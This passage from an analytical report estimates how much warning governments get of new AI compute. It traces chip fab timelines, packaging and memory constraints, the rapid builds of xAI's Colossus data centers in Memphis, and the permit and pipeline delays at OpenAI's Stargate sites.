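Intel and Samsung slowed down largely because they lacked customers, unlike the owners of the Vogtle reactors in Georgia, who wanted power as soon as possible and could not get it. In August 2026, *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (Vugrincic, 2026) reported that Intel was still adjusting the Ohio schedule to customer demand.

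A chipmaker without orders does better financially to leave its building empty and delay the tools, because it must write off equipment whether or not the machines are used. Samsung will write off Taylor's equipment over five years, and EconoTimes expects the cost to weigh on early earnings. TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025, and the tools began arriving about a year later.

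A company that chooses to delay a fab can also speed it up later. Intel canceled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity (James 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). By August 2026 it was paying overtime bonuses in Ohio to finish its complex there by 2031 (Hess 2026, *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction*).

Past fab delays are a poor guide to the next few years because the Ohio and Taylor delays came from weak demand for those companies' chips. If AI companies suddenly want far more chips, that cause of delay will disappear just when a government would most want extra time. Four fabs in one country are a small sample, but the schedule tightened in each case where demand rose.

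Ohio's first fab has no finished building yet, and TSMC will have taken about two years to go from a finished building to volume production in Arizona. Even a rush in Ohio would therefore give outsiders several years of notice.

### How long each stage takes

A US fab may need a federal environmental review before construction. These reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI, which expected them to matter less under current politics. TSMC's progress in Phoenix fits that expectation so far. In January 2026 the company was still applying for a permit for its fourth fab there. By July it had begun preparing the site, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC committed to another round of Arizona fabs that same month and broke ground on the fifth fab on December 4.

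Fabs take longer to build in the US than in Asia. US fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years on average, according to Epoch AI. TSMC normally takes two years to build and equip a fab in Asia. For its first Arizona fab, an early estimate in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* was at least two and a half years. The fab took about three and a half, from April 2021 to the fourth quarter of 2024.

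Asked about TeraFab, Elon Musk's plan to make chips for Tesla and SpaceX, Wei said there was no shortcut, Focus Taiwan reported. He said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach mass production. That total of three to five years starts with construction and leaves out permits, which Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years includes.

Progress is hardest to follow from outside once the building is finished. Crews install hundreds of machines, engineers adjust them until enough chips work, and each customer tests its own designs on the new line. Chen reported that machines would start moving into the second Arizona fab in the fourth quarter of 2026. With production due in the third quarter of 2027, installation and early tuning should take about nine months. At the first fab, TSMC was already installing the most advanced machines in mid-2023 and needed more than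 another year to start production. Its crews seem to have become faster with practice.

That pace casts doubt on the official date for the third fab. TSMC has promised production "by the end of the decade", but Chen puts the arrival of tools in September 2027. If production again starts nine months after the tools arrive, it could begin in mid-2028. Wei's estimate of one to two years would put it between late 2028 and late 2029. The slower estimate is safer because the third fab will use processes that are new to Arizona, but a government that planned for 2030 could still be a year or more late.

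Low yields can also delay output from a fab that looks finished. Liang (October 2026) argued in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that Samsung's prospects depended on competitive yields and steady output at Taylor, neither of which is visible in a satellite image.

### What outsiders can see early

Spending plans are the earliest public sign of new capacity. TSMC first planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to CEPA, a policy institute. As of July, that figure could reach $64 billion, according to *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026). Analysts' forecasts for 2027 averaged $75 billion and ran as high as $90 billion in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report with a transcript of TSMC's October earnings call. Such figures show that more capacity is coming, but they cover phone chips as well as AI chips and do not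 show which building the money will go to.

Orders for lithography machines are more specific. Epoch AI estimates that ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver a machine. If the machines for the second Arizona fab arrived with the other tools in late 2026, TSMC would have ordered them between about April and December 2025. Someone with access to ASML's order book might therefore have learned that the fab would open early before TSMC told investors in January 2026. The order would be a weaker clue to location, because TSMC can install the same machine in Taiwan. TSMC told investors in October that equipment was in short supply, so the delivery time may have grown since Epoch AI's estimate.

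Fab construction is easy to see and gives plenty of notice. The second Arizona fab was under construction by December 2022 and should open in the third quarter of 2027, which gives more than four and a half years of warning. A government that needs 12 months' notice could still act in time despite all the revisions in the table for that fab.

Companies sometimes announce a factory long after construction starts. In April 2026 TSMC announced a new 3-nanometer fab at Tainan, in Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2027. That is 9 to 14 months' notice for a factory that takes years to build, so TSMC had presumably started construction well before the announcement. In October it announced another fab at Tainan for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months ahead. Satellite images would have helped with the first of these, though they might not have shown what the building was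 for. A building's planned use can also change, as with TSMC's second fab in Japan, which the company now plans to use for 3-nanometer chips, due in 2028.

The best early information is private. TSMC discusses capacity with its customers at least two to three years in advance, according to a transcript on the industry site SemiWiki. It also checks whether they can use the chips they order. Wei said in October that TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect construction progress and power supply at US data centers, and that the results were good. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it treats unfinished data centers as useful evidence of demand.

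### More AI chips from existing factories

The supply of AI chips can also rise without a new fab, as AI takes a larger share of existing output. Let W be the number of wafers that go to AI chips in a year, s the share of total output that they represent, and g the growth of that total. From one year to the next,

$$\frac{W_1}{W_0} = (1+g)\,\frac{s_1}{s_0}$$

Suppose AI's share starts at the 12% that Epoch AI estimated for 2025, and new construction raises total output by 20%. If the share stays the same, AI chips get 20% more wafers. If it doubles to 24%, they get 2.4 times as many, and most of the increase comes from the larger share rather than from new construction.

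TSMC is already converting 5-nanometer tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometer chips and moving work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). Converted tools are already installed, so a company can skip much of the wait for new machines from ASML. TSMC is also getting more wafers out of the machines it has. It used to stop adding capacity to a chip generation once it reached its target size, but it has dropped that practice because AI customers want so many 3-nanometer chips, according to TrendForce (2026).

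All of this happens indoors. An analyst watching Tainan from orbit would see the new fabs and miss the converted lines.

Such shifts can't continue indefinitely. High-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue grew 22% from the previous quarter, while smartphone revenue grew 10%. The 68% is compatible with Epoch AI's 12%, because it measures revenue instead of wafers and also counts ordinary processors and networking chips. But it suggests that less phone capacity is left to shift than before, at least at TSMC. As that capacity runs out, growth will depend more on new fabs, and construction will become a better guide to AI supply.

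### Packaging and memory set the pace

Giving AI a larger share of wafers produces more finished chips only if there is enough advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. AI already uses nearly all of both, so AI companies can't get much more by outbidding other customers.

Packaging and memory were both still in short supply in 2026. Demand for TSMC's main form of advanced packaging was growing at roughly 80% a year, according to Wei's remarks on the news site t.media, and TSMC was rushing to triple its capacity. Wei expected supply in general to stay "very tight", and TechSoda said this would probably last three years. The memory shortage had also spread beyond AI. Memory makers build high-bandwidth memory from the same kind of wafers as ordinary memory, so each wafer they switch to AI leaves less for phones and computers. TSMC told investors in October that rising component prices were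 hurting consumer markets and that it was planning cautiously for 2027 as a result.

The shortages also worsen each other. TrendForce lists the base layer of high-bandwidth memory among the products that use TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, so making more memory for AI takes up some of the wafer capacity needed for AI chips.

A new packaging or memory plant is therefore better evidence than a new logic fab that AI chip output will grow in the next year or two. Almost everything an advanced packaging line makes goes into AI, whereas a logic fab may spend its first years making phone processors. Apple alone is taking more than 100 million chips from TSMC's Arizona fab in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

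Packaging capacity gives the clearest evidence of growth in AI compute, but it can grow quickly, so it gives less warning than fab construction. TSMC's nearly fivefold expansion took two years, about as long as it takes to put up the shell of a single US fab. The company started early construction on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 but has not announced which chips the plant will handle or when.

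### Total compute against single sites

A government that can predict total AI compute may not need to know when any one fab or data center will open. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At the central rate, it would reach ten times its present size in about 23 months, with a range of about 20 to 28 months across the interval.

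That is a spread of eight months. The target date for TSMC's second Arizona fab moved by as much as two years, and Intel's moved by five or six years.

Totals are steadier partly because errors cancel. Suppose the world had N data centers of equal size, and the compute in use at each one next year typically missed its forecast by a fraction σ. If ρ is the correlation between the errors at any two sites, the typical error in the total is

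$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

If 100 sites each have a typical error of 50% and the errors are independent, the total is typically off by 5%. The total is also steadier when owners move chips from a late building to one that is ready.

But AI sites share a supply chain, so their errors are not independent. Even a correlation of 0.2 raises the error in the total from the 5% expected with independent errors to about 23%, and adding more sites barely reduces it. A memory shortage affects every builder at once, as would an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan, where TSMC plans 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants over the next few years.

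Epoch AI's interval describes uncertainty about the growth rate so far. It doesn't include the chance that the trend will break, for example through the slowdown Edelman and Ho expect. The error also compounds, so the range widens from 2.7–4.1 times today's compute after one year to 7–17 times after two.

Growth in factory output would have been a poor predictor of this trend. TSMC expected its revenue to rise about 44% in 2026, a small fraction of the recent growth rate of AI compute. Much of the difference comes from better chip designs and a larger share of wafers going to AI, neither of which requires a new fab.

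Total compute is therefore the better basis for deciding when to prepare. A government that needs a year to write rules for ten times today's compute can start based on the trend, without waiting for satellite images of the building. The trend doesn't show who will hold that compute, even though the record for a single data center has grown at almost exactly the same pace, doubling every seven months.

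## Colossus: data centers built in months

In the spring of 2024, workers in Memphis, Tennessee, began turning a disused Electrolux appliance factory into a data center for xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. By early September the building held Colossus, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has since merged it into his rocket company SpaceX, which runs the data centers under the name SpaceXAI.

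xAI built Colossus in about four months, while Edelman and Ho would have expected it to take two years. Whether other builders can repeat this depends on which stages xAI did faster and which it skipped.

### What the 122 days cover

The usual figure for the build time, 122 days, comes from an Nvidia press release that TechPowerUp reprinted. That time covers both the building and the computer. Nvidia also said that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Later accounts mostly repeat the 122-day figure, including Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, a tour sponsored by the server maker Supermicro.

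Epoch AI's separate record is close to Nvidia's figure of 122 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared at the site. It lists 25,000 chips running on August 11 and all 100,000 on September 2, 131 days after the road appeared. Nvidia gave no start or end date, but if its count ended on September 2, it began on May 3. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, puts the machine's start in July, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 25,000 chips on August 11.

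Whichever of these dates is used, xAI started with a finished building, so it did not have to clear land, pour foundations or put up a roof. Its 122 days are best compared with the 150 days that Epoch AI allows from roof to first operation, which means xAI took about a fifth less time than normal. Skipping the earlier stages accounts for most of the gap between four months and two years.

The 122 days also exclude the time spent finding a site and waiting for chips. In Epoch AI's table, the lead time for buying chips is half a year. At that rate, xAI would have had to order its last H100s by about early March, before anyone built the road.

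xAI also avoided waiting for grid power. According to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, utilities told xAI that powering its first cluster would take years. xAI brought in mobile gas generators in June 2024 instead. By May 2025 the site had 150 megawatts from the grid, and xAI had asked for another 150.

The second half of Colossus seems to have gone more slowly than the first. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports that xAI said it doubled the machine to 200,000 chips in about 92 more days, which would mean early December 2024. According to Epoch AI, the full 200,000 were not running until February 17, 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000. Both dates may be right, because chips can sit in racks for weeks before anyone uses them, but only the later one matters to a government that cares about what the machine can train.

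### Colossus 2 by dated milestones

xAI repeated the method on a larger scale on the south side of Memphis, this time with a warehouse of about a million square feet that dated from 2023. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, say xAI bought it on March 7, 2025, along with about 100 acres next door. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has land clearing beside the building a week before that. The table follows Epoch AI's dates.

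| Date | What Epoch AI found | Estimated IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Land clearing starts | 0 |
| September 8, 2025 | 121 chillers in place; gas turbines not fully connected | None recorded |
| October 19, 2025 | First cluster, about 110,000 GB200 chips | 239 |
| January 13, 2026 | First array of large cooling fans almost complete, two more under construction | 239 |
| April 6, 2026 | Second cluster, 110,000 GB300 chips | 490 |
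| June 15, 2026 | At least 220,000 more GB300 chips | 946 |
| February 25, 2027 (forecast) | Third building complete | 1,531 |

The first cluster took 233 days, or nearly eight months, to build from bare ground. Ontiveros and colleagues gave a shorter time. They counted 119 chillers on August 22 and concluded that xAI had built 200 megawatts in six months, compared with 15 months for Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. But a data center needs electricity as well as cooling before it can train anything. The turbines were still not fully connected in September, and the computers started about two months after the chillers were in place.

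The full build to 946 megawatts took 15 and a half months. Epoch AI puts its cost at $35.8 billion, slightly above the range for which Edelman and Ho estimated a lead time of two to three years. Their lead time starts with planning, so the comparison slightly overstates xAI's speed, but the build still took much less time than they estimated.

Starting with an existing building does not guarantee fast construction, though. By early 2026 xAI owned a former logistics warehouse in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) still listed that building as under construction in September.

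Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, ranks Colossus 2 second in the world, behind a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It still lists the June figure of 946 megawatts of IT power for Colossus 2, so it may miss some growth since the summer. Epoch AI says its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives a range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts for Colossus 2.

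Anyone who followed the site from the start would also have been wrong about who would use it. xAI built it to train Grok, but by mid-2026 Anthropic was using it too and was renting all of Colossus 1.

### The gigawatt that came early

On January 17, 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running and was the world's first gigawatt-scale training cluster. He said it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*.

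Epoch AI disagreed within two days. It estimated from images of the cooling equipment that the site could cool only about 350 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. That was too little to run the advertised 550,000 chips at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

The claim doesn't hold under other definitions of power either. Epoch AI's figure for IT power that week was 239 megawatts, or about 335 megawatts of total facility power at the 1.4 ratio it assumes for companies like xAI. Adding Colossus 1 would bring the total to roughly 810 megawatts, still less than a gigawatt.

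By the same arithmetic, total facility power at Colossus 2 was about 690 megawatts on April 6 and 1,320 on June 15. The site therefore reached one gigawatt between 11 weeks and five months after Musk announced it. It had not met his target of 1.5 gigawatts by April as late as November, according to Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI had also been too optimistic. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025, projected that the site would pass a gigawatt in February.

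The figures the company gave investors after going public fit the outside estimates much better. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported that it had 1.4 gigawatts of "nameplate compute" at the end of June. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power for the two Memphis sites add up to about 1.29 gigawatts. For the end of March, the figures are 1 gigawatt and about 0.83. A government would do better to rely on the quarterly reports than on the posts on X.

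Musk's claims were too early but right about the direction of growth. An official who dismissed the January post as hype would have been right that week, but the site almost quadrupled its IT power by the middle of June.

### Power without waiting for the grid

A data center can't open until its slowest part is ready, so buying an empty building doesn't help if the grid connection takes three years. For most large sites the slowest part is power, so a developer in a hurry usually has to generate electricity on site.

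For Colossus 2, xAI bought a closed Duke Energy power plant in Southaven in mid-2025 and ran medium-voltage lines across the state line to the data center. It installed trailer-mounted gas turbines, many of them rented, on the plant's land. Cleanview dates 18 of them to the summer of 2025 and 27, with 495 megawatts, to late that year. By mid-May 2026, Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images, with about 1,300 megawatts. State regulators counted 69 by July, with about 1,775 megawatts, according to Gaffney in *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*.

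Rental firms can move such machines quickly because they are already built. Two-thirds of the order book of Solaris, a listed rental company, was for xAI, and in 2025 Solaris expected to have 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. Southaven alone passed that figure about a year early. An analyst who relied on Solaris's published accounts in 2025 would have estimated the scale roughly correctly but expected it much too late.

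xAI also installed batteries, which can absorb sudden swings in demand when thousands of chips start or stop together. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reported 720 Tesla Megapacks, each a container-sized battery, in a satellite image from July 2026. The company had disclosed little about them.

The grid eventually started to catch up. On August 20, 2026, the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, approved more than 100 megawatts for the SpaceX affiliate that owns Colossus 2. On November 29, Musk posted that the site was "connecting" at 500 kilovolts and would get almost another gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found no confirmation from TVA of the connection's size, route or date, and noted that SpaceXAI has to build the lines and transformers itself.

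These dates give a rough estimate of how much time the turbines saved. The first cluster started running on October 19, 2025, and the large grid connection was still under way on November 29, 2026. If xAI had waited for that connection, the cluster would have started at least 13 months later. A smaller connection might have come sooner, since the Memphis utility was studying options from 260 megawatts upward in May 2025. Gaffney quotes a Cleanview estimate that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 239-megawatt cluster would earn around $3 billion in 13 months.

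With that much money at stake, other developers have a strong reason to copy the method. SemiAnalysis expects more than 40 gigawatts of data centers with on-site power by 2028. The supply of rental turbines is limited, though, and Solaris owned only 600 megawatts of them when Ontiveros and colleagues wrote.

### Permits that lag behind the machines

xAI's turbines caused a dispute at each site. In Memphis the permit for Colossus 1 covered 15 turbines, and aerial photographs showed as many as 35. In Mississippi, state regulators treat a turbine on a trailer as mobile and let it run for up to a year without an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that federal law counts these machines as stationary, because they can't move under their own power.

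xAI went from land clearing to a working cluster in less than eight months, so a rule that applies only after that one-year exemption could not have delayed the build.

In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP, with the law center and Earthjustice, sued over what they called a "personal power plant". In mid-May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut down the turbines, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. In June the Justice Department moved to intervene on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security.

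The plaintiffs believed they were suing over 33 turbines, but the regulator then confirmed 46. They lived near the plant or represented people who did, so they had a strong motive to count the turbines accurately.

In July 2026 SpaceXAI and the state agreed that the temporary turbines would be removed by July 2027. In March regulators had issued a permit, which they later upheld, for 41 permanent turbines totaling about 1.2 gigawatts. None of these were in place in mid-May. Replacing 1,775 megawatts of temporary capacity with 1,200 megawatts of permanent capacity would leave a gap of almost 600 megawatts while SpaceX wants to expand, which may be why it needs power from TVA.

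### The plan for 2027

SpaceX has since announced a much bigger expansion. On August 4, 2026, it told investors it expected more than 2 gigawatts of compute by the end of the year. Musk said the total at the end of 2027 might be "closer to 10 gigawatts" than to 5. Later in the call he gave a tentative target of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling, and said about 15 was likely after allowing for delays, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). The 10 and 15 gigawatt figures roughly agree, since 15 gigawatts of facility power would support about 11 of IT power at the 1.4 ratio of facility to IT power.

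On October 20 SpaceX raised the compute target to 13 gigawatts or more. Going from 2 to 13 gigawatts in one year means adding about 2.75 gigawatts a quarter, compared with the 0.4 gigawatts SpaceX added in the second quarter of 2026.

Signs of the plan were visible by November. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, another SemiAnalysis report, Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction across several sites and said they had identified more than 9 gigawatts. Some of this capacity is at Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in Texas. They expect one new building in Memphis to take about five months and another, just south of the state line, about four. They think SpaceX can reach 13 gigawatts, and say readers called even the earlier 10-gigawatt target impossible.

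They could trace a little over 8 gigawatts of power to Musk's companies, which was less than the capacity of the data centers he was preparing. They also say the company often finds electricity for a site only after construction has begun.

Another doubt is whether SpaceX has enough money. Cape Fear Advisors' investment newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026) calculated from SpaceX's own figures that 13 gigawatts would cost at least $225 billion in 2027. SpaceX had $100 billion of cash and securities at the end of June. It spent about $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter, and would need to spend about three and a half times as fast to reach $225 billion in a year. The cost could be higher. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 come to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and eleven more gigawatts at that price would cost over $400 billion.

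*SpaceX Tesla AI Buildout Looking Super Risky* (Beyond The Hype, 2026) argues that Grok needs only a few hundred megawatts, so the expansion depends on customers such as Google and Anthropic, whose contracts let them leave on 90 days' notice. It expected Google to leave within weeks or months and Anthropic sometime in 2027. SpaceX points to its orders in response to such doubts, and it told investors in August that new data centers were paying for themselves in less than a year.

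Both sides have an interest in the answer. SemiAnalysis sells data about these sites, and the two skeptical newsletters write for investors who might sell the stock. The physical evidence supports an answer in between. If SpaceX finishes everything it had under construction in November and has 2 gigawatts by New Year, it will have 5 to 6 gigawatts. The rest of the plan needs sites where construction had not started.

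Few of those sites will look like data centers in the local records. On September 1 Southaven approved a "data storage warehouse" of about 660,000 square feet on land its police department had used for training. The city's zoning rules allow storage warehouses, including those for data, in industrial areas. One alderman, Charlie Hoots, voted against the design and told Strebig that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished".

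### How much warning each build gave

The table again allows 12 months for the government to decide and act. The first sign can be a published forecast or plan, as well as visible work.

| Capacity | First visible | In use | Warning window (months) | Usable window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 100,000 chips | April 24, 2024 | September 2, 2024 | 4.3 | −7.7 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | February 28, 2025 | October 19, 2025 | 7.7 | −4.3 |
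| Colossus 2, 946 MW, from land clearing | February 28, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 15.5 | 3.5 |
| Colossus 2, 946 MW, from SemiAnalysis's gigawatt forecast | September 16, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 8.9 | −3.1 |
| Colossus 2, third building (forecast) | By June 15, 2026 | February 25, 2027 | At least 8.4 | At least −3.6 |
| SpaceX's 2027 target | August 4, 2026 | December 31, 2027 | 16.9 | 4.9 |

The figure for Colossus 1 overstates the warning time. An analyst who wasn't already looking for xAI would have learned nothing from a road beside an empty factory. The generators that arrived in June were a much clearer sign, but they gave at most three months' warning.

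The two rows for the same 946 megawatts differ by more than six months because it is easier to spot a site than to predict its final size. In February 2025, the evidence was bare ground next to a warehouse. By September, Ontiveros and colleagues knew about the chillers, the power plant and the turbine orders, and correctly predicted a site of more than a gigawatt. A government that acted on their report the day it came out would still have been three months late.

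Only the 2027 plan leaves a comfortable margin, and the government has to rely mostly on Musk's statements to act on it. A site that takes five months to build can break ground in July 2027 and still open by the end of the year, so a lack of construction in late 2026 is only weak evidence that the capacity isn't coming.

Orders gave the earliest sign of the expansion. SemiAnalysis says it told its paying clients on June 23, 2026, that an order for another 5 to 10 gigawatts in 2027 was circulating in the supply chain. Musk told investors about the plan six weeks later.

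## Stargate: delays and changed plans at OpenAI's sites

SpaceX controls its Memphis data centers and can rent turbines when it needs them, while OpenAI depends on partners. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers, with the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Developers construct the buildings, Oracle or SoftBank buys the computers, and OpenAI runs its models on them. These partners sign contracts with each other, apply for permits and report to their own investors, so there is far more paperwork for a Stargate site than there was for Colossus. The dates in the paperwork often differ from those in the companies' statements.

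### Seven sites in April 2026

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found signs of development at all seven US sites in April 2026. Together, the sites should reach more than 9 gigawatts of total facility power by 2029, slightly less than New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI estimates that this could run the equivalent of 20 million H100s, which would match the world's total AI compute at the end of 2025.

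| Site | Developer | Work began | Running, April 2026 (GW) | Planned (GW) | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Q2 2024 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Q3 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Q3 2025 | 0 | 2.0 | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Q3 2025 | 0 | 1.2 | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | Q4 2025 | 0 | 2.2 | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Q4 2025 | 0 | 1.4 | Q4 2028 |
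| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Q1 2026 | 0 | 1.3 | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Q4 2025 | 0 | Under 0.3 | Unknown |

Five sites have the same completion date, although the largest is nearly twice the size of the smallest and their start dates are up to nine months apart. The date is probably based more on the program's 2029 target than on separate evidence about each site.

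In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had postponed several of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle reportedly delays several new OpenAI data centers because of shortages*. Bloomberg's sources blamed shortages of labor and materials and said the size of the projects had not changed.

Oracle would have to speed up to meet even the later date, the end of 2028. It is due to own the computers at five of the sites, where 8.1 gigawatts are planned and 0.6 were running in April. Finishing the rest on time means adding about 0.7 gigawatts a quarter. In December 2025, Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyurk, said the company had delivered roughly 0.4 gigawatts in one quarter across all its customers.

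Milam County and Lordstown, where SoftBank is due to own the computers, had also fallen behind an earlier goal. OpenAI had said the two sites could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027. By April, Epoch AI expected Milam County at the end of 2028 and could give no date for Lordstown, where it saw cleared land but no large data center under construction. The Lordstown site is mainly a factory for AI servers, and the town has banned future data centers.

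Satellite images from February and March showed foundation work at the Wisconsin and Michigan sites. Both will use grid power, so they do not need their own gas plants. Residents have opposed the Michigan project.

### Abilene

Crusoe started work at Abilene in the second quarter of 2024, at least six months before OpenAI announced Stargate. An analyst with satellite images could have predicted a very large data center, but the images would not have shown that it was for OpenAI.

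According to SemiAnalysis, the first 200 megawatts at Abilene took 15 months. In December 2025 Magouyurk said the site was "on track", with more than 96,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips delivered. Each of the site's eight buildings holds about 50,000 chips, so the delivered chips were enough to fill almost two. By April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were running, with about 200,000 chips.

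Epoch AI first expected the site to reach its full 1.2 gigawatts in July 2026, then in the third quarter, and later in November. If the November date holds, the other four buildings start up between the spring and late autumn. April's 0.6 gigawatts is a safe minimum for what the site can run now.

Abilene's slip from July to November 2026 adds about 15% to the total construction time of a project that began in 2024. But the July forecast dates from November 2025, when about eight months of construction remained, and the slip adds about 50% to that remaining time. A government that applied the 15% figure to a site in its last year of construction would expect far too short a delay, which is the mistake Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn about.

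Abilene will have taken about two and a half years from the start of work to full capacity, and somewhat longer counting the planning. That is close to Edelman and Ho's estimate for a site costing a little over $30 billion, which is what Abilene would cost at Colossus 2's price per gigawatt. Colossus 2 reached a similar size in about half that time.

OpenAI also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the plan, and Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 megawatts. An analyst who relied on the original plan would have predicted the construction correctly but attributed those 900 megawatts to the wrong company.

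### Project Jupiter and its air permits

The most heavily documented delay is at Project Jupiter in Santa Teresa, Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The developers, STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets, have talked of investing up to $165 billion in four buildings on 1,400 acres. Oracle is the tenant and OpenAI is the user. The site is to generate its own electricity from gas, so it needs a state air permit and a gas pipeline.

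*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, traces both through the official filings. On November 17, 2025, the state received separate permit applications for two gas-fired plants. A plant that can emit at least 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source and faces a stricter review. The proposed limits were 248.90 tons for the eastern plant and 249.97 tons for the western plant.

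State officials called both applications incomplete in December. They calculated that the eastern plant could emit up to 521 tons and the western one up to 388, and said limits so close to the threshold would be hard to enforce. They accepted the applications as complete in January. In March they postponed their decision from April 22 to July 21 and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and the developers' intention to change the plans.

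The developers had not settled on their equipment either. The western application listed 34 turbines of two different makes, "depending on availability for purchase".

On April 27 Oracle withdrew both applications and applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, and Oracle expected them to emit only about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides. Local television covered Oracle's announcement of the change in June (Lopez 2026, *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions*). Anyone following the state's permit files could have known more than five weeks earlier.

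### The pipeline

Fuel cells still need gas. Transwestern, part of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, agreed in September 2025 to supply the site by August 15, 2026, through a new line called Green Chile. In January 2026, Transwestern asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines, for fast approval.

The pipeline's size gives an independent check on the size of the data center. If V is the gas delivered each day in millions of British thermal units, h is the energy in each unit (0.293 megawatt-hours) and η is the share that becomes electricity, the average power in megawatts is

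$$P = \frac{V\,h\,\eta}{24}$$

The contract was for 400,000 units of gas a day. Fuel cells typically convert about half of the energy in gas into electricity, so this would supply about 2.4 gigawatts, close to the 2.2 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimated and the 2.5 gigawatts that the developers planned. An analyst could have made this estimate from a gas filing before the buildings had foundations.

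The route crosses land that New Mexico holds in trust. The state land office refused permission on March 20. On April 13 FERC staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off, which gave the companies 30 days to resolve the objection. They did not, and on May 15 FERC opened a full review and asked for a route that avoided state land. Transwestern replied in sworn filings that no such route was workable.

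The land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused again on July 15, and wrote that the project would bring "no significant benefits for state lands". On August 14 Transwestern told FERC that the line would open on February 1, 2027, almost six months late (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). That date seems to depend on FERC overruling the state. FERC could do so, because the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that companies with a federal pipeline certificate can take state land. But New Mexico's attorney general has called FERC's review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*), so the state may well continue to fight.

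### Oracle's date and SemiAnalysis's date

SemiAnalysis warned its clients in March that Project Jupiter would be late, and in May it told them about the pipeline. On June 10 Oracle told investors it would begin delivering the site to its customer in the first half of 2027. Eight days later Knuhtsen and colleagues published a forecast that had moved the date for first power from 2027 to 2029.

| Source of the date | When published | What the date marks | Date |
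|---|---|---|---|
| Project's public schedule | Before March 2026 | On-site power plants start operating | Q4 2026 |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | Whole campus complete | Q4 2028 |
| Oracle | June 2026 | Delivery to the customer | First half of 2027 |
| SemiAnalysis | June 2026 | First power | 2029 |
| Bloomberg, on Oracle's plan | September 2026 | Data center comes online | 2028 |

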